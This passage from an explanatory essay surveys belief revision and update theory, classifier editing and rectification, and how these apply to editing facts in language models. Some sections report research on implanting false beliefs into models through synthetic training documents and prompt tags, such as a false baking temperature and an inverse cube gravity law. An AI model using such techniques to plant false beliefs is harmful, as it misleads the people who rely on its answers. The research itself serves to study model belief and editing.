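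When beliefs must be written as Horn rules, which have the form "if these things hold, so does that", evicting one world can force the removal of another. Let p be "A is on the table" and q be "B is on the table". Suppose that nothing is known, so all four worlds are possible, and the request is to evict the world where both p and q are false. The three remaining worlds are only A, only B, and both. Horn rules cannot express this set, "p or q", because any Horn rules that admit "only A" and "only B" also admit the empty table. The largest subsets they can express have two worlds each: "only A" and "both", described by p, or "only B" and "both", described by q. To stop believing that the table might be empty, a person therefore has to start believing either that A is on it or that B is. Either choice removes one more world than requested, and the request gives no reason to prefer one over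 the other.

The AGM remedy of keeping only what the best candidates share does not help here, because the candidates are sets of worlds instead of sets of beliefs. The only world in both candidates is the one with A and B on the table, so the person would end up believing both p and q. Guimarães and colleagues therefore use a selection function to pick a single candidate.

The person also cannot undo the eviction. If the choice was p and a later request puts the empty table back, the worlds are "only A", "both" and "neither", which the Horn rule "if q then p" describes exactly. "Only B" is still missing, although it fitted the original knowledge. Erasure guarantees recovery through E5, but eviction cannot, because it drops extra worlds to get a finite description and the later request does not list them.

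Reception also has side effects. Someone who is certain that only A is on the table, and must now allow for "only B", must also allow for an empty table. In Horn logic, reception has a single closest answer because the intersection of two representable sets of worlds is also representable. The paper asserts that eviction has a single closest answer there too, but it proves this only for reception, and the example with p and q has two answers.

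### When no answer is closest

In some languages, whatever result is chosen, another would keep more. Guimarães and colleagues give an artificial example in which each world is a fraction and the language can only state that the fraction lies between two given fractions, endpoints included. Evicting 1 from "between 0 and 1" could give "between 0 and 0.9", but "between 0 and 0.99" also excludes 1 and keeps more. Because any such range can be extended further without reaching 1, no operation can satisfy finite retainment here.

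The same thing happens in ALC, a standard description logic. Description logics are languages for defining categories and relations, and people use them to build formal vocabularies called ontologies. A possible world in such a logic consists of individuals, the categories they belong to and the relations between them. Suppose that an ontology places no limits on anything, and the request is to evict every world in which the line of managers above Ann never ends. An ontology can limit the line to ten managers, or to a thousand. If a finite ontology meets the request but excludes some finite length, a slightly longer ontology could allow that length too and would keep more worlds. If a finite ontology allows every finite length, it also allows the endless line, as Guimarães and colleagues prove by working through the ways of building an ALC sentence, and so it fails the request. Therefore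 no finite ontology is the closest.

They examined nine logics. Five, including propositional logic and Horn logic, always have a closest answer for both operations, while ALC has no such guarantee for either. The other three guarantee it for only one operation. Graham Priest's three-valued logic, for example, supports reception but not eviction. That logic counts a sentence with the value "unknown" as satisfied, so the world in which everything is unknown satisfies every set of sentences, and no request can remove it.

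When no closest answer exists, Guimarães and colleagues suggest either refusing the change or adding a further rule to narrow the candidates. Someone limiting Ann's managers would have to pick an arbitrary number. A limit of a million would work in practice, but a theory of minimal change would not select that limit or any other.

### Accepting and rejecting at once

Ozaki and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts* that when a request has both additions and removals, performing a reception and an eviction one after the other can fail in either order. They change the definition of a category, and each of their cases is an individual together with its relations to others. Their example uses a small description logic that has "and" and "has some" but lacks "or" and "not".

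In terms of families, the category is "has a child". The request is to accept a person whose only child is a doctor without children, and to reject a doctor whose child and grandchild are not doctors. Making these changes one at a time can fail in either order. If the rejection comes first, the definition has to become narrower, and the postulates permit "has a great-grandchild" as one result. The person to be accepted has no great-grandchild, and the closest definition that also covers this person is "has a child", which covers the rejected doctor again. If the acceptance comes first, it changes nothing because the person already has a child, and the rejection can again produce "has a great-grandchild", which excludes the person.

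Yet the definition "has a child who is a doctor" meets both demands. The postulates even permit it as a result of the rejection step alone, so the two-step method would have worked with that choice. The method fails because the choice in the rejection step doesn't depend on the cases to accept. Ozaki and Ribeiro therefore define a single operation that takes both lists together. They call it revision, though it differs from AGM revision.

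A request to accept some cases and reject others can be met only if the two lists do not overlap and the language can separate them. ALC cannot express counts, so it cannot distinguish a person with one child from a person with two if the children are alike in every respect ALC can describe. A request to accept one of these people and reject the other therefore has no solution.

Among the definitions that meet a request, the joint operation selects one that changes as little as possible. A case counts as changed if it switches sides in either direction, and a definition is ruled out if another one switches only some of the same cases. This comparison can leave ties. Suppose the definition is "B and C", the language has only "and", and the request is to accept something that is A and C but not B, and to reject something that is none of the three. "C" meets the request but also adds things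 that are only C. "A and C" keeps those out but drops things that are B and C without being A. Neither set of changes contains the other. Ozaki and Ribeiro break this tie with an extra postulate that forbids dropping any old case when the old definition already excludes every case to be rejected. That selects "C". A matching postulate forbids adding new cases when the old definition already covers every case to be accepted. When the request requires both adding and dropping cases, neither postulate applies, and the theory does not rank losing an old case against adding an unwanted one.

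Ozaki and Ribeiro show that, for definitions in ALC, reception and eviction each have a closest answer when the request lists finitely many cases, each case is finite and tree-shaped, and the vocabulary is finite. For reception, a closest answer is no longer guaranteed if either the list or the vocabulary may be infinite.

### Editing a classifier

A classifier answers one yes-or-no question about each case, such as whether a bank should grant an applicant a loan. In *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, Schwind, Inoue and Marquis ask how a classifier should change when an expert supplies cases it gets wrong. They treat the classifier as a propositional formula that is true of the applicants it accepts. Researchers have translated decision trees, random forests and some neural networks into formulas with the same outputs, so this approach covers them.

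Both a body of knowledge and a classifier correspond to a set of truth assignments, but the sets mean different things. Only one of the worlds that fit a body of knowledge can be the actual world, and learning something means eliminating some of them. A classifier can correctly accept many cases at once, as when a bank lends to both Bob and Cindy. Suppose the bank accepts two profiles, and an expert points out that it should accept one of those two and also Bob's. AGM revision would keep only the profile that is in both sets, so the bank would reject Bob, whom the expert wanted to add, and the other old profile, which nobody had questioned. The consistency postulate doesn't make sense here either, because a classifier that accepts nobody is merely strict, not contradictory like a body of knowledge that fits no world.

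Schwind and colleagues therefore wrote new postulates for a positive edit, which adds cases to accept. In these postulates, φ is the old classifier, μ is the set of new positive cases, and φ ⊕ μ is the edited classifier.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | μ ⊨ φ ⊕ μ | The edited classifier accepts every new case. |
| P2 | If μ ⊨ φ, then φ ⊕ μ ≡ φ | If the old classifier already accepts them all, nothing changes. |
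| P3 | If φ<sub>1</sub> ≡ φ<sub>2</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub> ≡ μ<sub>2</sub>, then φ<sub>1</sub> ⊕ μ<sub>1</sub> ≡ φ<sub>2</sub> ⊕ μ<sub>2</sub> | Wording makes no difference. |
| P4 | If ψ ⊨ φ ⊕ μ, then φ ⊕ μ ≡ φ ⊕ (μ ∨ ψ) | Adding cases to the request that the edited classifier accepts anyway makes no difference. |

P1 assumes that the expert is right. Learning algorithms that allow for mistakes in their examples don't satisfy it.

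In the loan example, a profile records whether an applicant has a high income, owns a home, has no debts, and has repaid an earlier loan, which gives 16 possible profiles. The bank's classifier accepts applicants with a high income, a home and no debts, whether or not they have repaid a loan, so it accepts two profiles. Alice, who works there, knows of three people it wrongly refuses. Bob has a low income and no home, but he has no debts and has repaid a loan. Cindy and Dan both have a low income, a home, some debts and a repaid loan. Alice wants the classifier to accept these people and future clients like them.

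Schwind and colleagues define several operators. Two of them measure the distance between profiles by the number of features on which they differ.

| Operator | What it does when it has to change the classifier | Who gets a loan afterwards | Profiles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Adds the new cases and nothing else | The two old profiles and the two new ones | 4 |
| Min-generalization | Accepts exactly the profiles that lie between a new case and the nearest old positive case, endpoints included | Anyone who has repaid a loan and also owns a home or has no debts | 6 |
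| Dilation | Widens the old set by equal steps until it takes in every new case | Anyone with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 |
| Trivial | Accepts everyone | Everyone | 16 |

Given the same two profiles to accept, the classifier ends up accepting 4, 6, 14 or 16 of the 16 profiles, depending on the operator. According to Schwind and colleagues, all four operators satisfy P1 to P4, although the definition of min-generalization needs an extra clause stating that nothing changes when the classifier already accepts the new cases. A fifth operator, called drastic, also satisfies the postulates. It accepts only the two new profiles, so it refuses all the bank's previous customers.

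The postulates alone therefore do not prevent loss, because once one new case conflicts with the old classifier, they place almost no limit on what happens to the other cases. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem yields a ranking of worlds, but the corresponding theorem for positive edits yields only a function from sets of cases to sets of cases, with four conditions that restate P1 to P4.

Min-generalization looks like the most sensible of the four, but it refuses some applicants the bank used to accept, namely those with a high income, a home and no debts who have not repaid an earlier loan. The result also depends on the order of the edits. If Alice adds Bob first, the classifier accepts anyone who has no debts and has repaid a loan. If she then adds Cindy and Dan's profile, the nearest accepted profile differs from it only in having no debts, so the operator keeps those two profiles and drops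 the rest, including Bob's, even though the edit was only supposed to add people.

A negative edit adds cases to reject. It applies a positive edit to the class of refused applicants, then swaps the answers back. Erosion, the negative counterpart of dilation, shrinks the accepted set by equal steps until the unwanted cases are outside it.

Erosion can undo an earlier dilation. After the dilation that brought in Bob, Cindy and Dan, the classifier accepts 14 profiles. One is that of Emir, who owns his home but has a low income, some debts and no repaid loan. Alice is certain that he should not get a loan. One step of erosion excludes him and leaves the eight profiles with at least two of the three original qualifications (high income, home, no debts). The negative edit generalises from Emir as freely as the positive edit did from Bob, Cindy and Dan, so the classifier rejects those three again,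 since each has only one of the qualifications.

Schwind and colleagues deal with this by defining a full edit, which must satisfy both lists together. Their postulates F1 to F5 combine those for positive and negative edits. One way to satisfy them is to generalise from one list only. The bank can dilate to take in Bob, Cindy and Dan and then delete only Emir's profile, which leaves 13 profiles. It can also erode first and then add the positive cases one by one. The original classifier already rejected Emir, so the erosion changes nothing and the result has 4 profiles. Both procedures meet the request, and the postulates do not favour either. They even permit an operator that responds to this request by accepting only Bob's profile and the one that Cindy and Dan share. Schwind and colleagues leave open how to characterise full edits in general.

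### Rectification

Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, describe a stricter operation called rectification, which corrects a classifier Σ with a set of rules T that experts consider more reliable. A rule can concern one profile or many, and a classifier may give each case several labels, such as whether to grant a loan and whether to offer a credit card.

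Rectification has six postulates. The result must be a classifier that gives every case a definite answer (RE1). A case keeps its old answer if that answer agrees with every label that T settles for the case (RE2). The new answer for each case must agree with every label that T settles (RE3). If T is contradictory as a whole, nothing changes (RE4). The result does not depend on wording (RE5) or on irrelevant variables (RE6).

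With a single label, only one operation satisfies these postulates, as Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2022) prove in *Rectifying Mono-Label Boolean Classifiers*. For any given case, T can require acceptance, require refusal, require nothing, or contradict itself. If T requires nothing or contradicts itself, it settles no label, so RE2 keeps the old answer. If T requires the answer that the classifier already gives, RE2 keeps it again. If T requires the opposite answer, RE3 demands that answer, and RE1 rules out giving both or neither. That settles every case, so the whole classifier is determined:

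new classifier ≡ (old classifier ∧ ¬N) ∨ P

P is true of the cases that T consistently requires the bank to accept, and N is true of the cases that T consistently requires the bank to refuse. If the old classifier and the rules are both written as logical circuits, a computer can construct the new formula in time proportional to their combined size.

A different loan example illustrates the operation with three features: whether a person has a low income, has repaid an earlier loan, and has debts. The bank's odd classifier accepts people with a high income who have not repaid a loan, and people with a low income who have debts. Alice supplies one rule to accept anyone with a low income and no debts, and another to refuse anyone who has not repaid a loan.

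| Income | Repaid a loan | Debts | Old answer | Alice's rules require | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | No | Accept | Refusal | Refuse |
| High | No | Yes | Accept | Refusal | Refuse |
| High | Yes | No | Refuse | Nothing | Refuse |
| High | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Nothing | Refuse |
| Low | No | No | Refuse | Both at once | Refuse |
| Low | No | Yes | Accept | Refusal | Refuse |
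| Low | Yes | No | Refuse | Acceptance | Accept |
| Low | Yes | Yes | Accept | Nothing | Accept |

The new classifier accepts only people with a low income who have repaid a loan. It follows Alice's rules wherever they are consistent and keeps the old decisions everywhere else, including the refusal of people with a high income, a repaid loan and no debts. Alice would surely want these people accepted, but neither of her rules covers them.

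When cases have several labels, rectification is no longer unique. Correcting the loan label of a case may also change its credit card label, because Coste-Marquis and Marquis do not assume that the labels are independent. One of their operators changes as few labels as possible, but the postulates do not require this. So even in rectification, a correction can spread, but only to other labels of the same case.

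Rectification is provably distinct from both revision and update. Suppose the only rule is to accept applicants with a low income, a repaid loan and no debts, whom the old classifier refuses. The classifier and the rule are logically consistent, but both can hold only if no such applicant exists. Revision would therefore combine them and conclude that there are no such people. Update also fails if it measures nearness by counting changes. It starts from the world where such a person applies and is refused, and looks for the nearest worlds that obey the rule. In one the bank accepts the person, and in another it still refuses but the applicant now has debts. The old classifier accepted people with a low income, a repaid loan and debts, so the result would contain both answers for them and would no longer be a classifier.

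Coste-Marquis and Marquis compared rectification with the two sets of postulates. Every rectification operator violates four of the six revision postulates, including success. Of the first eight update postulates, every rectification operator satisfies U2, U3, U4, U7 and U8 and violates U1 and U5, while only some satisfy U6. The table contains a harmless violation of U1, which requires the new information to hold afterwards. Alice's rules contradict each other for people with a low income, no repaid loan and no debts. Taken literally, the rules imply that there are no such people. The classifier still has to give an answer if such a person applies, so it cannot satisfy everything that the rules imply.

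### Generalising and preserving

To generalise, an operation has to change the answers to some cases outside the request. Rectification changes none of these answers, so it can't generalise. In the first loan example, with four features, it would add Bob's profile and the one that Cindy and Dan share, exactly as the basic operator does. It would still refuse someone who has a high income but otherwise matches Bob, although she is a better risk than he is. Min-generalization accepts her, but it also refuses some of the bank's old customers.

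Minimal change does not determine which answers should follow from the new cases. Alice knows that a higher income should never count against an applicant, but this knowledge is in neither the old classifier nor her list of cases. She could add it as a rule and rectify with that. The operation would then generalise as far as her rules do, so she would have to foresee the consequences herself, which is also the difficulty with writing out the keep list.

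The language can also force an unwanted generalisation. Rectification can leave every other case unchanged because propositional formulas can describe any set of profiles. But suppose the bank's rule has to remain a list of conditions joined by "and". It must now cover four profiles: the two old ones, Bob's, and the one Cindy and Dan share. These have no feature in common, since incomes differ, Bob has no home, Cindy and Dan have debts, and one of the old profiles has no repaid loan. The only such rule that covers all four has no conditions, so it gives everyone a loan. As the minimal change, Reception would return that rule, which accepts the same 16 profiles as the trivial operator. If the bank also had to reject Emir while keeping both old profiles, no rule in this language would meet the request. With "or" available, the bank could meet it by adding two profiles and changing nothing else.

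## What the update postulates would require of a language model

Nobody can list the possible worlds that fit a language model, but anyone can ask it questions before and after a change. Most of the update postulates compare the results of changes, so they translate into experiments on copies of the same language model. "Believes" means here only that a language model behaves as if a statement were true, which is how Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use the word in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

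### Tests on copies of a language model

Each experiment starts with fresh, unedited copies.

| Postulate | Experiment | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Success (U1) | Make Burnham prime minister, then ask who leads the British government in many different wordings. | The answer is always Burnham. |
| No needless change (U2) | Request an answer that the language model already gives, such as Paris for the capital of France. | No answer to any question changes. |
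| Consistency (U3) | After the edit, ask who is prime minister, what job Burnham has and what job Starmer has. | All the answers can be true together. |
| Syntax irrelevance (U4), rewording | Edit one copy with "The prime minister is Andy Burnham" and another with "Andy Burnham is the prime minister". | The two copies agree on every question. |
| Syntax irrelevance (U4), different weights | Make the same edit in two language models that behave alike but have different weights. | They still behave alike. |
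| Requests made together and singly (U5, U9) | Edit one copy with "Burnham is prime minister and Manchester has a new mayor". Edit another with the first half only, then give it the second half as a fact in the prompt. | The copies agree, unless the first half alone had already ruled out a new mayor. |
| Requests that guarantee each other (U6) | Edit one copy with "Burnham is prime minister" and another with "Manchester's mayor has become prime minister". | If each copy also accepts the other's statement, they agree on every question. |
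| Alternatives (U7) | Edit one copy with "Burnham is prime minister", one with "Manchester has a new mayor", and one with "at least one of these is true". | Whatever the third copy believes follows from the beliefs of the first two put together. |

Strictly speaking, U7 and U9 apply only if the language model started with a single complete description of the world. The table omits U8 because it applies to several such descriptions.

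U1, the success postulate, requires at least that the model give the new answer when the question is reworded. In the logical theory, a body of knowledge contains all its consequences, so U1 also covers questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the altered language model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model used the false temperature in such tasks when given an instruction before the conversation or after training on thousands of invented documents, but mostly did not after an edit that overwrote single associations in its weights.

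U2 looks like the easiest postulate to test, but the tester must first decide what the language model already believes, since it rarely gives an answer with probability 1. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) uses the common rule that a person believes a statement if its probability reaches some threshold above one half. Suppose that the threshold is 0.7, and that the probabilities are 0.65 for only A on the table, 0.15 for both A and B, and 0.2 for only B. The person believes that A is there (0.8) and that exactly one object is there (0.85). Now the robot makes sure that A is on the table. If only B was there, both objects are there now, so the probability of exactly one object falls to 0.65, below the threshold. The person rightly loses that belief, even though they already believed that A was on the table. A fair test of U2 therefore uses answers that the language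 model gives with near certainty.

The rewording test is hard for methods that edit triples of subject, relation and object. The subject is the office in "The prime minister is Andy Burnham" and the man in "Andy Burnham is the prime minister". Whoever makes the edit has to choose one form, but U4 requires the result to be the same for both. U7 is a different problem, because it involves updates that contain "or", which a triple can't express. Documents written for training can say that one of two things happened, so a developer could use them to test U7.

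The postulates do not require two edits to give the same result in either order, although developers might expect this. Suppose only A is on the table, and the robot is told to put B on the table and then to leave exactly one object there. It ends with only A or only B on the table. If the instructions are reversed, the first changes nothing and the second adds B, so both objects end up on the table. The order should affect the result in this case, but not for two unrelated edits, such as a new prime minister and a corrected birthplace. The operators of Winslett and Forbus give the same result in either order for separate basic statements. The operator based on the drastic distance does not, although it satisfies all nine postulates.

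That operator can also discard nearly everything, so a developer has to check the keep list separately even after a perfect score. A perfect score would also not show that the language model had carried out an update, because, as Eva and colleagues point out, revision has the same postulates for success, syntax irrelevance and U5, and U2 and U3 are weakened versions of what revision requires.

### One picture, a distribution or several personas

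U8 requires an update to treat each old world separately. A language model assigns probabilities to its answers, which suggests a distribution over worlds. If it instead held a single complete picture of the world, there would be only one world to update, and revision and update would coincide.

The philosopher David Lewis described the probabilistic form of update in 1976 and called it imaging. Each world where the new fact p is false gives all its probability to the nearest world where p is true. Worlds where p is already true keep what they had:

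Pr<sub>p</sub>(w) = Pr(w) + the sum of Pr(v) over all worlds v where p is false and whose nearest p-world is w

This applies to each world w where p is true, and every other world ends with probability 0. The usual probabilistic form of revision is conditioning. It discards the worlds where p is false and divides the remaining probabilities by Pr(p), so that they add up to 1 again. The two rules give very different results when the new fact is "B is on the table":

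| World | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is on the table | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B is on the table | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both are on the table | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Probability that A is on the table | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

If a friend looked and saw B, A cannot be on the table, but if the robot put B there, A is as likely to be on the table as before. Lewis regarded both imaging and conditioning as minimal changes, in different senses. In a passage that Eva and colleagues quote, he wrote that imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds", while conditioning keeps the ratios between the probabilities of statements that imply the new fact.

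Conditioning also requires the new fact to have had some probability beforehand, as *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)* (2017) notes. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but very small ones also cause problems. Suppose that an older language model gives "Burnham is prime minister" a probability of one in 10,000, mostly because of a political novel in its training data. Conditioning would multiply the probability of the novel's version of events by 10,000. Imaging would start from the world as the model describes it and change the prime minister.

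Eva and colleagues prove that imaging combined with a threshold always satisfies U1, U3, U4, U5 and U7. It can violate U2, as the example with a threshold of 0.7 shows. They also find that conditioning satisfies all the revision postulates if the person's beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences, and the threshold is at most about 0.618. A tester therefore has to set the threshold before counting violations.

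The tester also has to decide which probabilities to use. Hase and colleagues point out that a language model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can assign a probability of 0.8 to "Cowboy Carter" as the name of Beyoncé's last album, or a probability near 1 to the words "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the first probability to 0.95 may leave the stated confidence at 80%.

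Imaging suggests a test based on which worlds the language model itself treats as near. On Robert Stalnaker's account, "if p were true, q would be true" holds in a world if q is true in the nearest world where p is. Lewis showed that the probability of this conditional equals the probability of q after imaging on p. Bonanno (2024) likewise derives both updated and revised beliefs from the conditionals a person believes beforehand. A developer could therefore ask the model before the edit, "If Burnham became prime minister, would he still be mayor of Greater Manchester?" and ask after the edit whether he is mayor. The model should give "yes" the same probability both times.

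The wording of the conditional matters, as a well-known pair of examples used by Eva and colleagues shows. If Oswald *didn't* shoot President Kennedy, someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. The first kind of conditional predicts the result of a revision, and the second predicts the result of an update. A language model that expects the wrong consequences before the edit will still pass the test if the edit produces the same wrong consequences.

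A language model might also have no single distribution. Hase and colleagues describe a view on which a network trained on text by many authors simulates those authors. On this view, the model's only beliefs are those of whichever person it is imitating, and an edit consisting of one bare sentence does not specify whose beliefs should change.

For updates, *Imaging all the People* by Leitgeb uses a generalised form of imaging in which an old world can divide its probability among several new ones, in shares set by a transfer function. If an attempt to take a banana from a basket succeeds nine times in ten, the world where the banana is in the basket transfers 0.9 of its probability to the world where it isn't and keeps 0.1. Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that these are exactly the rules that give the same result whether people update separately and then average their probabilities, or average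 first and then update.

Leitgeb's example has two people who are unsure what is in a fruit basket.

| Contents | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple and a banana | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A pear | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| An apple | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

They then hear that there is no banana in the basket. If somebody has taken any banana that was there, both people use imaging, and the average probability of an apple is 1/2 whether they image or average first. If there never was a banana, they use conditioning, and the average is 7/20 if they condition first but 1/3 if they average first. The answers differ because conditioning the average gives more weight to the first person, who had thought a banana less likely.

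The two people could also be personas that a language model adopts equally often. To record a real change, a developer can edit each persona without changing how often it appears. To correct an old mistake, the developer would also have to make the personas that were closer to the truth appear more often. Even recording a real change requires the personas to share one transfer function, which Leitgeb expects only from people with the same causal background knowledge. A character in a novel set in 1950, for example, has a different prime minister, and the handover of 2026 should not change that.

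### Which operation each request needs

The prime minister example is a case of update, so imaging is the right standard. The handover gives no new information about 2025, so the language model's probability that Starmer was prime minister that year should not change. Conditioning on "Burnham is prime minister" could instead shift probability toward worlds in which Starmer never held the office.

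The birthplace request is a revision, and imaging gives the wrong result for it. Suppose the language model has mixed up two women of the same name, and assigns probability 0.7 to a dentist from Leeds and 0.3 to an architect from York. Given that the woman comes from York, it should assign probability 1 to the architect. Imaging changes each world as little as possible, so it assigns probability 0.7 to a dentist from York. The original request put her profession on the keep list, which would be a mistake if the wrong birthplace came from such a mix-up. A correction can be evidence about other answers, so a developer sometimes needs to know why the answer was wrong before writing the keep list.

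The request to remove private details needs neither operation, since the address is still correct. Contraction comes closest, because it gives up a belief without accepting its negation, but the model could still disclose far too much. If the man lives next door in the nearest worlds where the belief is false, a language model that has suspended judgement in the logician's sense might answer that he lives at number 12 or number 14. He asked that the model not talk about his address, and a theory of what to believe cannot express that request.

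### What the request leaves open

Several of the problems that Hase and colleagues raise concern what counts as a correct edit. One is that a request may leave many possible worlds open, as when an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. If Obama is American and Trudeau Canadian, making both American or both Canadian takes one change, while making both French takes two. Update by counting changes therefore narrows the possibilities to "both American or both Canadian". A language model that afterwards named one country with confidence would have gone beyond the request. General imaging could divide the probability evenly between the two, but an even split is a further assumption.

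Counting changed facts is less helpful when the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. Every other address is one change away, so the house next door and a lighthouse in Orkney count as equally near. People know that the house next door is likelier, but the theory assumes a closeness ordering and doesn't specify it, so the ordering has to come from someone's knowledge of how such changes happen. The problem grows with the size of the change. Hase and colleagues ask what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, and whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought cheese home.

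Background beliefs cause a different difficulty, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" means the same as "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence about ravens. Its strength depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, it proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, it is almost no evidence. Two language models with different background beliefs may therefore both be right to draw different conclusions from the same fact.

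This fits the theory, because the old body of knowledge K is one of the two inputs to every operation. The correct result depends on K, so a fair test compares an edited language model with its own earlier beliefs instead of with one answer key for all models. Imaging also separates two kinds of background belief. Beliefs about the present state of the world go into the probabilities, while beliefs about what each change leads to go into the transfer function. In practice, though, the tester would have to find out what the language model believed on every relevant point before the edit, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had considered this.

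Missing context is the easiest of these problems to repair. Editing data sets contain requests such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or explanation. If someone has moved the tower, this is an update, and Seattle remains the right answer to where it stood in 1962. If the tower was always in London, this is a revision, and much of the model's information about Seattle's history has to change. If a stranger typed the sentence into a chat window, the right response may be to doubt it. The postulates don't allow for doubt. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes belief revision as treating the new information as correct beyond any doubt. Whoever makes the request therefore has to decide whether to trust the source, say whether the world has changed, and state which rules stay fixed.

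Two proposals supply some of this. *EVEDIT* (2024) defines an edit by the current knowledge, the new fact, and a "deduction anchor", the part of the current knowledge assumed to stay true throughout. The rule that nobody is both prime minister and mayor could be part of such an anchor. Slocum and colleagues write a "universe context" for each fact, several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length, or something might keep it the same, and the writer can specify which. The writer thus picks out one world by hand, so no ordering is needed.

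### Whether language models have beliefs to revise

All these tests presuppose that a language model has reasonably stable beliefs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether the probabilities that language models state could belong to one distribution. They asked about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score 95% or more on a review site, and looked for three kinds of incoherence: giving one event different probabilities under different descriptions, giving exclusive outcomes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and rating a narrow event as likelier than a broader one that includes it. Someone who bet at such odds could be certain to lose. For example, a person who pays 0.6 for a bet on one outcome and 0.5 for a bet on the only alternative spends 1.1 and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs.

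Probabilities from separate conversations often broke these rules, while the stronger language models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable distribution, because the language model can use its earlier answers to make the next one consistent. An edit to the weights affects every conversation, so coherence across conversations is the relevant measure. A test of U4 or U6 should therefore first measure how inconsistent an unedited language model's answers are across conversations.

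Beliefs that developers implant by training can be quite stable. Slocum and colleagues told their altered language models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. Beliefs from training on invented documents mostly survived, except those that contradicted basic knowledge, while beliefs from prompts often collapsed. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet identified the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Both behaviours are possible in a collection of personas but not in a consistent body of knowledge.

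Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a language model believe a claim just by placing it in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put unfamiliar false facts in the tag and measured how often the model's answers relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. Readings of the model's internal activity showed no sign that it represented the tagged facts as false. Under repeated challenge, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs produced by training on one particular fact. In Eva and colleagues' terms, the tag creates a supposition, a provisional change of belief that ends when someone removes the tagged sentence.

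Language models have trouble withdrawing information inside a conversation. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight language models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had priority, the one with the highest score. All of them chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, 93.1% of the new answers were correct. When the original candidate also had the highest score, the answer should have stayed the same, but only 46.7% of the new answers were correct. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised this figure to 74.5%. The models often dropped the conclusion when they lost one reason for it, and so failed to keep what the request left untouched.

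Language models do better when they receive evidence and have room to reason. Filbry and colleagues found that without such reasoning, they generally violated Bayes' rule, the standard rule for conditioning on evidence. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in cases with a known answer and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. This revision happens within a conversation and does not change the model's weights.

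Whether training itself amounts to rational belief change is a separate question. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, studies small networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and writes their behaviour as sets of logical sentences. Operations that satisfy the AGM postulates can reproduce the sequence of belief sets a network passes through in training. This does not show that training preserves much at each step, because the postulates allow many different rankings of worlds. Strict minimal change is also not always a good way to learn. Aravanis cites work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets in which conditioning, under suitable assumptions, could find the truth in every learnable case, while minimal revision failed in some.

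Hase and colleagues doubt that ordinary editing uses any ability to revise beliefs. A few training steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more probable after "Beyoncé's latest album is" look more like next-word prediction than belief revision, and the original training never required the network to update on changes in the world. They mention one piece of contrary evidence, that language models sometimes learn more from sources that proved reliable during fine-tuning. In their own experiment, edited probabilities differed from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A language model that can work out the consequences of a new fact given in a prompt may therefore fail to show them after an edit, because the edit changed the weights without using that reasoning.

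## How editing methods write a new answer into the weights

Many editing methods treat one layer of a language model as a memory and overwrite an entry in it. Unlike rows in a database, these entries share the same weights, so overwriting one can change others. Linear algebra gives an exact test for when such side effects are unavoidable.

### A layer as a memory

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token of the text, and every layer adds something to those lists. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from one token to another. The rest, the feed-forward network, handles each token separately. It turns the hidden state into another list of numbers, the key, and multiplies the key by a matrix of weights. It then adds the result, the value, to the hidden state. With W for the matrix, k for the key and v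 for the value:

v = Wk

Each number in the value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the key. The matrix therefore works like a lookup table that returns a value for any key.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. Using 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then reran the noisy version many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its original values. Restoring states just before the answer raised the probability, as expected, but so did restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where a single state recovered up to 8.7 percentage points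 on average. Further tests traced this middle-layer effect mainly to the feed-forward networks.

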